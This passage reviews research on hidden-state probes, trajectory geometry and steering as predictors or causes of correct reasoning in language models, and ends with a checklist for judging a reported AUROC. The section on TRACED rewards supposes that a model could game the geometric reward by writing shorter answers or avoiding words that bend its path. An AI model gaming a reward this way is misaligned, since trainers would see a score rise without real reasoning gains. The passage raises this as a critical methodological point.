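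Better ranking also doesn't guarantee better selection. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, PAIR had an AUROC of 0.91 and a probe applied 80% of the way through had 0.68, but both chose correct answers for 80.7% of questions. Some of PAIR's other leads are small. On the 150 MATH-500 test questions, it chose two more correct answers than the pre-answer probe for Qwen3-4B and three more for the R1-trained model.

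He and colleagues also illustrate the value of matching positions by measuring how well groups of states agree with their labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.36 when they labelled states by step number and 0.53 when they labelled them by slot. But they held the question fixed only in the second measurement, so the improvement may not come from the slots.

### Earlier claims under the same check

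The predictor in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* is the most vulnerable to this problem, because the study mixed very easy and very hard questions. Its inputs also include the first hidden state of the response, which depends almost entirely on the prompt. Most questions had all three traces right or all three wrong, so the paper treats AUROCs for single questions as only descriptive. Retraining the predictor on the first state alone would be a simple check. If the AUROC stayed near 0.88, the rest of the path would be adding nothing to the prediction.

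Sun and colleagues always chose the most probable token, so they have only one trace per question and can't run a within-question test. Vilas and colleagues computed each AUROC over all traces of a dataset. Their route-finding problems varied in size by design, so the scores could partly reflect problem size. They could calculate within-question values from the five traces they already have for each problem.

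Choosing among several traces of one question is a fairer test, because the question's difficulty is the same for every candidate. The right baseline is the average accuracy of a single trace. If three of five traces are correct, a random choice is right 60% of the time, and choosing by score has to do better than that. He and colleagues don't report this baseline for best-of-32 selection, so we can't tell whether the pre-answer probe's 58.7% on GSM8K is better or worse than picking at random.

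Majority voting is a second baseline, since it only requires counting the answers. In a separate test by He and colleagues on MMLU exam questions, a vote among 32 answers raised Llama's accuracy from 68.2% to 75.0%, while Qwen3-4B's barely changed. They didn't apply PAIR to those questions.

The early-acceptance rule of Vilas and colleagues applies one threshold to all questions, so it is not a pure selection test. For Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus on science questions, the rule based on aligned change accepted an answer early on 44.6% of questions, and 88.1% of those answers were right. A score that reflected only difficulty would also accept answers mostly on easy questions and be right on most of them, though Vilas and colleagues take results like this as evidence that high scores pick out reliable traces. Over all the questions, the rule saved tokens but reached 69.6% accuracy, slightly below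 the 70.2% from voting.

### What else differs between two traces of one question

Comparing traces of the same question controls for difficulty, but the traces can still differ in length, wording and when they reach an answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether several of these differences could explain a probe's predictions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe used the first 48 tokens of answers to synthetic logic questions, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

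On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules. The baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combined, they reached 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain included zero, running from −0.006 to 0.109.

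The probe still passed the within-question test on this set, scoring the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%. Across all 237 available pairs, Kirin found that the incorrect answer usually stated its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs with that order correctly, but only 52% of the others. The signal therefore reflected more than question difficulty, but it mostly tracked how soon the model would commit to an answer. The text revealed this too, since a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, which is compatible with chance.

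Kirin also describes a mistake in testing whether hidden states add predictive information to simpler measurements. Earlier versions of the analysis compressed 24,576 hidden-state values and a few simple features together into principal components. The simple features kept almost no weight, so the "combined" predictor relied almost entirely on the hidden states. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards fixes this.

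When questions have too few traces each for a within-question test, researchers can adjust for known properties of the question and trace. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, with 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models in thinking mode. They removed what a regression could predict from trace length, difficulty rating, source dataset, answer length and whether the answer was a number.

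| AUROC for correctness | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe after removing the five variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Classifier using 11 features of the text | 0.778 | 0.773 |

Much of the signal remains after controlling for rated difficulty, though the rating captures only some of what makes a question hard for a particular model. The text classifier used features such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were. The probe beat it by less than 0.05, the margin Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as meaningful. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved prediction by 0.034 to 0.041, so the two don't contain exactly the same information.

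*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a stricter baseline that included each question's broad category, and the categories differed greatly in how often the model was right. Hidden states raised the accuracy of predicting correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline that used only the prompt. Within two of the categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points, both within the noise.

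### Length as the remaining explanation

Length is a particular problem for path scores because some of them depend on it directly. If every 500-token block lies 5 units from the previous one, the cumulative change is 45 for a trace of 10 blocks and 95 for one of 20, whatever the model is doing. Net change is divided by the number of blocks, so it tends to shrink as traces get longer. If the incorrect traces of a question tend to be longer, both scores will separate them from the correct ones even in a within-question test. Correcting for length can even reverse the sign of a result, as Gjølbye and colleagues found for difficulty.

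Sun and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. Their step-count classifier reached 0.649, while their late-step features reached 0.852 at the best layer. They also resampled the traces to balance length between the correct and incorrect groups, and the late-step features still reached 0.847. This is good evidence that length doesn't drive their result. Difficulty still could, because two questions that both take five steps can differ in how often the model gets them wrong.

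Vilas and colleagues responded differently and tried choosing the shortest of the five answers to each problem. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with majority voting.

| Shortest of five answers | Science | AIME | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen | +1.0 | −6.7 | +1.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | −1.0 | −10.0 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.5 | +10.0 | −5.6 |

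The average change is −1.4 points, and they conclude that length alone is an unreliable guide to correctness. But the results are mixed, and each 10-point swing on AIME comes from only three problems. Voting is also a demanding comparison. Choosing the shortest answer could do worse than voting and still beat the average single answer, in which case length would be somewhat informative about correctness.

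Their largest gain from a path score was 14.1 points, for cumulative change with Qwen3-14B on AIME. Choosing the shortest answer also gained most with that model and benchmark, so length may explain much of the gain. Length doesn't explain the results for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus on AIME, where cumulative change gained a point and choosing the shortest answer lost ten. Computing the AUROC of the token count on the same traces as the path scores would make the comparison much clearer.

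### Transfer to other tasks and formats

A predictor that detects something general about reasoning should also work on questions and layouts it wasn't trained on. When Sun and colleagues' late-step predictor was transferred, its score fell from 0.87 to between 0.60 and 0.73. On MMLU and on free-format GSM8K answers, it did no better than counting steps had done on the original data (0.649).

Their probes for step number did much better, with best-layer accuracies of at least 0.85 on MATH-500 and MMLU. Sun and colleagues conclude that the structure of the path is general, while signs of correctness depend on the kinds of error each task produces. That could explain the drop on MMLU, but it explains the free-format result poorly, because those answers involve the same kind of question. The hidden states had also shifted, with an average cosine of only about 0.41 between the two formats. Retraining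 the predictor on free-format answers would show whether the signal had disappeared or only changed direction.

Good transfer wouldn't settle the matter either, because a predictor that relies on question difficulty might well carry over from one mathematics dataset to another. A predictor that transfers well would still need the within-question test.

### Does motion add anything to position?

In Sun and colleagues' layer averages, adding movement to the final state raised the AUROC by only about 0.02, and at the best layer this gain disappears. Averaged over three random seeds, the state before the answer marker had an AUROC of 0.859 by itself and 0.853 with the last movement added.

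There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from this kind of feature. A linear classifier that receives the final state $h_T$ and the last step $h_T - h_{T-1}$ computes

$$w_1 \cdot h_T + w_2 \cdot (h_T - h_{T-1}) = (w_1 + w_2) \cdot h_T - w_2 \cdot h_{T-1}$$

The "movement" is a weighted sum of two positions, so before any compression it gives the classifier nothing that the previous state wouldn't. Speed, directness and curvature aren't linear in the states, so a test of whether motion matters should add them to a predictor that already has the positions.

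### A checklist for a reported AUROC

1. Find out which traces the AUROC compares. If it mixes questions, look for the within-question value, along with the number of questions that had both correct and incorrect traces.
2. Check that all traces of a question are on the same side of the training split, and that the researchers chose the layer on separate data. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports the best layer using the same scores that selected it, which tends to inflate the result.
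3. Compare the predictor with one that sees only the question, including the hidden state at the end of the prompt. When Kirin added that state to the baseline, the first 48 tokens still contributed about 0.05.
4. Compare it with the token count and the point where the model first states an answer. Then repeat the test on correct and incorrect traces of similar length.
5. Give a text classifier the same tokens. If it does as well, reading hidden states may not be worth the trouble.
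6. Start with a single state, then add the other states in shuffled order, and only then add speed, directness or curvature. Any gain at the last stage is the evidence for motion.
7. If the score chooses between answers, compare it with the average single answer, the shortest answer and a majority vote.
8. Test the predictor without retraining on another task and another format. If it fails, retrain it there before concluding that the signal is absent.

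## Changing the path to test whether it matters

To find out whether the path's shape affects the answer, a researcher has to change the path during generation and see whether the answers change. Editing recorded states afterwards, as Gjølbye and colleagues did, is not enough. A predictor based on the path's shape could pass every check for difficulty, length and wording even if the shape had no effect. In the fence-post trace, for example, a model that starts with one more post than gaps gets the right answer without backtracking. Its path would probably be straighter whether or not straightness helped.

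### What an intervention has to hold fixed

Steering can move every state without changing the path's shape. If the same vector $c$ is added to all of them, each step stays the same:

$$(h_t + c) - (h_{t-1} + c) = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

Adding a fixed vector to every hidden state at a layer shifts them all equally, so speed, directness and curvature at that layer change only if the model starts writing different text. Steering experiments on single behaviours such as backtracking mostly use a fixed vector, so they test whether the position of the states matters rather than the shape of their path.

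A test of shape has to move some states more than others. In the earlier example, the path through (0,0), (3,0), (3,4) and (6,4) has a directness of 0.72. Moving the third point down by 3 raises this to 0.87, and moving it up by 3 lowers it to 0.51. Both moves are the same size and leave the endpoints unchanged. An improvement after the first move could still occur only because (3,1) is a better position. But the move that straightens a path differs from one path to the next, so position would be unlikely to explain a benefit across many paths. Random moves of the same size are again the control.

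The text should also stay fixed, because different words produce different hidden states. A researcher can feed the model the same trace with and without the change to the path, then compare the probability of the correct answer.

The choice of layer matters even more. No attention layer uses the last layer's output, so changing the path there can affect the reasoning only by changing the odds of the next word. Three of the main steering experiments appear to act at this layer.

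### Steering towards the average correct path

Sun and colleagues tried to bring straying solutions back to a typical correct path. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K:

1. Collect the final-layer states just before each step marker in correct training solutions, and reduce them to 128 principal components.
2. Average them for each step number. The averages $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ form what they call the ideal trajectory.
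3. In a new solution, measure the local deviation $\delta_j = \lVert z_j - \mu_j \rVert$ of the state $z_j$ at step $j$, and keep a running total of these deviations.
4. If either number passes its threshold for that step, move the state towards $\mu_j$ along the 32 leading components.

The local threshold catches a sudden departure and the cumulative one catches slow drift. For example, deviations of 8 at each of four steps never pass a local threshold of 10, but by the fourth step they pass a cumulative threshold of 20.

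Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step ones. These percentages are consistent with totals of 171 and 65 questions, which would mean net gains of 13 and 5. At least 97% of initially correct answers stayed correct. Almost nothing changed on problems with five steps or fewer. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because short solutions are already stable, but longer solutions also give the method more chances to intervene.

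This correction alters the path's shape because it moves individual points, but it targets an average position. The study doesn't report the directness or curvature of the corrected paths, or a comparison with random vectors of equal size. If the correction acts on the output of the final layer, as the description suggests, it directly affects only the word that would otherwise have been "Step". The model might then add another sentence to the current step before moving on, which could well improve the answer even if the path's shape doesn't matter.

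### A direction for ending the reasoning

Sun and colleagues also computed a vector for ending the reasoning. Within each training problem, they subtracted the state before each step marker from the state before the answer marker, then averaged the differences. Adding this vector should end the reasoning sooner, and subtracting it should prolong it. They applied it to the last five layers or to five middle ones. A change in the middle layers can reach later tokens through attention, so it can affect more than the next word.

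The length of the reasoning changed fairly steadily with strength up to about 0.8. Accuracy changed by only about one point up to 0.4. Beyond 0.8, the model repeated the same steps in loops, so the extra length was no longer extra reasoning. Subtracting the GSM8K vector in the middle layers raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine questions out of 500. The vector is the same for every problem, so the experiment tests position along one direction. Without a comparison with random vectors, we can't tell whether the loops are specific to this direction or would follow any disturbance of that size.

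They then compared intervening on every question with intervening only on the 12.3% of questions where a classifier predicted failure. Some interventions inserted text such as "Wait, let me double check" just before the answer. The last column of the table gives the expected change from intervening on a random 12.3% of questions, which is 12.3% of the change from always intervening.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Always | When failure predicted | Random 12.3% (expected) |
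|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 | −0.20 |
| Insert "Check" sentence | −11.70 | +0.23 | −1.44 |
| Insert "Wait" sentence | −30.50 | −0.68 | −3.75 |
| Insert "Hmm" sentence | −36.00 | −0.61 | −4.43 |
| Prolong, last layers | +0.45 | +0.76 | +0.06 |
| Prolong, middle layers | +0.38 | +0.76 | +0.05 |

Most of the improvement that Sun and colleagues emphasize, up to 35.4 points over always intervening, comes from leaving 88% of the questions alone. Random selection is a fairer comparison, and the classifier clearly beats it, partly because the flagged questions have fewer correct answers to spoil. Inserting "Step" repaired 26 of the 90 flagged wrong answers and broke 14 of roughly 72 flagged right ones. A classifier that recognized only hard questions would have the same advantage, so the result is weak evidence that the path matters.

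### Steering by phase

He and colleagues used their PAIR directions, which separate correct from incorrect traces of the same question, to steer the same Llama model. Each of five slots along the trace has its own direction $w_b$ and score $s_b$. When a state $h$ scores below a reference level $\tau_b$, the software adds $\lambda w_b$, where

$$\lambda = \min\{\lambda_{\max},\ \alpha\,(\tau_b - s_b(h))\}$$

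The reference level is the lower quartile of the scores of successful training states, so steering leaves states that already look typical of success unchanged. The controls used steering in one slot at a time.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.3 | 42.0 | 74.6 |
| Slot 1 only | 83.3 | 47.3 | 76.0 |
| Slot 2 only | 82.6 | 44.7 | 70.6 |
| Slot 3 only | 80.0 | 42.0 | 69.3 |
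| Slot 4 only | 79.3 | 42.7 | 76.0 |
| Slot 5 only | 79.3 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| All slots in turn | 84.6 | 47.3 | 76.0 |

On MATH-500 and the logic task, steering through all the slots gave the same accuracy and the same rates of repaired and broken answers as steering in the first slot alone, so the later directions added nothing. Steering works best early, even though the scores separate traces best late. He and colleagues attribute this to how much of the reasoning an early change can still affect.

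The gains are small in number of answers. The reported percentages are consistent with 150 questions for each mathematics set and 75 for the logic task. Full steering corrected 12 wrong answers on GSM8K and made 4 correct ones wrong; on MATH-500, the counts were 11 and 3. A two-sided sign test gives p-values of about 0.08 for GSM8K and 0.06 for MATH-500. On the logic task, steering corrected 11 answers and made 10 wrong, as an arbitrary disturbance might. The study doesn't report the obvious comparison, which is steering with a random vector of equal length.

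The direct effect of the steering on the path was also small. The largest push was 5 units on the mathematics sets and 2.5 on the logic task, while Sun and colleagues measured average distances of about 76 to 170 between steps in the same model and layer. He and colleagues steer at the final layer, so no later layers receive the altered state, although they write that it passes to the remaining layers. The pushes must work by favouring some next words over others. Multiplying each direction by the unembedding matrix would show which words it favours.

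### Transplanting the dynamics of a reasoning model

Harrasse and colleagues came closest to intervening on movement. They took the switching model fitted to a reasoning model, with its regimes and rules of motion, and used it to steer the corresponding base model. Every 20 tokens, the software

1. encodes the base model's current state and finds the nearest regime of the reasoning model;
2. looks up the most likely next regime in the transition table;
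3. predicts the next state twice, once with the table's usual probabilities and once with that regime made far more likely;
4. converts the difference between the predictions into a vector of fixed length, at most 8 units, and adds it to the hidden state.

They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. The table gives the share of these problems solved at least once in eight steered attempts.

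| Steered base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SVAMP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.22 | – |
| Llama-8B | 0.46 | 0.33 | – | 0.28 |

Harrasse and colleagues selected problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, so its score on them was zero by construction. They take the improvement from zero as causal evidence that the dynamics matter, but some improvement would be expected without steering. If the base model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, but eight fresh unsteered attempts would succeed at least once 34% of the time. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing at random would give at least one correct answer in eight attempts 57% of the time, about twice the steered result. The experiment needs eight new unsteered attempts at each problem, and eight more with random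 vectors of the same length.

The method may also transplant less than its name suggests. Regimes in the reasoning models persist about 80% of the time, so the most likely next regime is usually the current one. The method therefore mostly pushes the base model's state toward the regime it is already nearest to, instead of leading the model through a sequence of phases. The push acts at layer 27 of the Qwen model and layer 31 of the Llama model, which Harrasse and colleagues list as the final layers, so, like the other two methods, it can affect later states only through the words the model writes.

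### Pruning unpromising beginnings

The same switching model can also be used to choose between traces without altering them. In a method called PrefixGuard, Harrasse and colleagues first gave each regime a value based on how often traces that visited it succeeded. A reasoning model then wrote four beginnings, each up to a quarter of the token budget. PrefixGuard scored them partly by how much time they spent in regimes associated with failure, and kept the best one. The reasoning model completed that beginning and wrote some more traces from scratch, and PrefixGuard used a second fixed score to select the final answer.

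PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, a majority vote among sampled answers, in 11 of 12 settings. Its accuracy was 4.5 points higher on average across all 12.

| Gain over self-consistency (points) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | +7.9 | +6.7 | +3.6 | +4.1 |
| Qwen-14B | +4.2 | +4.7 | −2.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B | +0.5 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +7.8 |

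The direction is consistent, but some of the gains are based on very little data. For Qwen-14B on SVAMP, voting averaged 87.5% with a standard deviation of 21.7. That would fit three runs at 100% and one at 50%, so a single bad run would account for the whole 12.5-point difference. The reported sample sizes are also doubtful. The paper lists 18 GSM8K questions for Qwen-14B, but PrefixGuard scored 91.7% in every run, which would be about 16.5 questions out of 18.

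Pruning is a form of selection, so it can test whether the regimes predict success but can't show that they cause it. The gain could also come from the final selection score or the additional traces. Keeping one of the four beginnings at random, with everything else unchanged, would isolate the value of the pruning.

### Rewarding the shape during training

Jiang and colleagues used shape itself as a training signal. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, here eight. Standard GRPO compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

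$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The model learns to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. The reward is the usual one for a correct and well-formatted answer, plus 0.1 times the TRACED score. That score is normalized displacement per token minus normalized curvature.

| Accuracy (%) | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, MATH | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.93 | 24.60 | 62.25 | 44.00 |
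| Ordinary GRPO | 39.65 | 28.33 | 67.83 | 47.20 |
| GRPO with TRACED | 43.97 | 30.65 | 71.22 | 50.10 |

The added reward improved on ordinary training by 2.3 to 4.3 points. Of these experiments, only this one directly targets displacement and curvature. But Jiang and colleagues don't report either quantity after training, so we don't know whether the paths changed shape. They also report no repeated runs, and reinforcement learning results can vary from run to run.

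They describe tie-breaking as one benefit. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, the ordinary rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, but the TRACED score still ranks the answers. In that case, the geometry of the paths alone determines which answers are favored. The score's small weight of 0.1 doesn't reduce its influence here, because the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. Suppose four wrong answers have a TRACED score of +1 and four have −1. The rewards differ from their average by ±0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.1 turns this into ±1. A weight of 0.01 would give the same result.

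A model could raise this score without reasoning better. Writing less could be enough, because the score divides displacement by path length. Ending on an unusual token far from the rest would also raise it, and the model could learn to avoid words that bend the path. In the fence-post trace, leaving out the "Wait" sentence and the correction might make the path shorter and smoother, but the answer would remain the uncorrected 12.

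Two more training runs would help separate these possibilities. One would reward short answers directly. The other would compute the same score along eight random directions instead of the eight that TRACED fits to correct and incorrect traces, as a control equivalent to steering with a random vector.

### Rewarding a final state and steady confidence

*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* introduces GeoFaith, which adds two internal signals to GRPO. For the first, a separate network compresses and reconstructs the last hidden state of the reasoning, and the reward is higher when the reconstruction is less uncertain. For the second, GeoFaith inserts the model's final answer after each chunk of the trace and measures the entropy of the model's predictions over that answer. It penalizes entropy that jumps, oscillates or stays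 flat.

The first signal uses one position and none of the intermediate states, and the second uses output probabilities, so neither measures the shape of the hidden-state path, despite the word "dynamics". The table gives averages over four benchmarks in mathematics, logic, science and answering questions from several documents.

| Accuracy (average tokens) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
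| Before training | 32.4% (4,000) | 66.0% (6,500) |
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.9% (3,500) | 69.6% (4,900) |
| With final-state reward only | 45.2% (3,200) | 70.1% (4,400) |
| With entropy reward only | 46.2% (1,900) | 69.4% (3,300) |
| With both | 51.8% (1,800) | 73.9% (3,100) |

Using both rewards together improved accuracy by more than four points over ordinary GRPO. Neither reward helped much alone, and in three of four cases accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO. The rewards may complement each other, or the differences may partly reflect variation between runs. Latent-GRPO, an earlier method that bases its reward on how hidden states cluster, scored below ordinary GRPO with both models. Accuracy fell when the weight on GeoFaith's internal rewards was too high.

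The entropy reward accounts for most of the shortening, and its formula may explain why. Flat entropy receives the largest of the three penalties, and entropy counts as flat if it changes by less than 0.1 per chunk on average, whether the model is stuck or already sure of the right answer. In the fence-post trace, checking the answer of 13 would probably leave the entropy almost unchanged, so the reward could discourage a useful check.

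The paper uses "faithful" in a limited sense here as well, to mean reasoning that three language models rated as valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. In the smaller model, the share of steps rated faithful rose from 54.7% under ordinary GRPO to 57.0%, and in the larger one it rose from 76.9% to 82.6%. Because these ratings concern the written text, they can't establish that the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.
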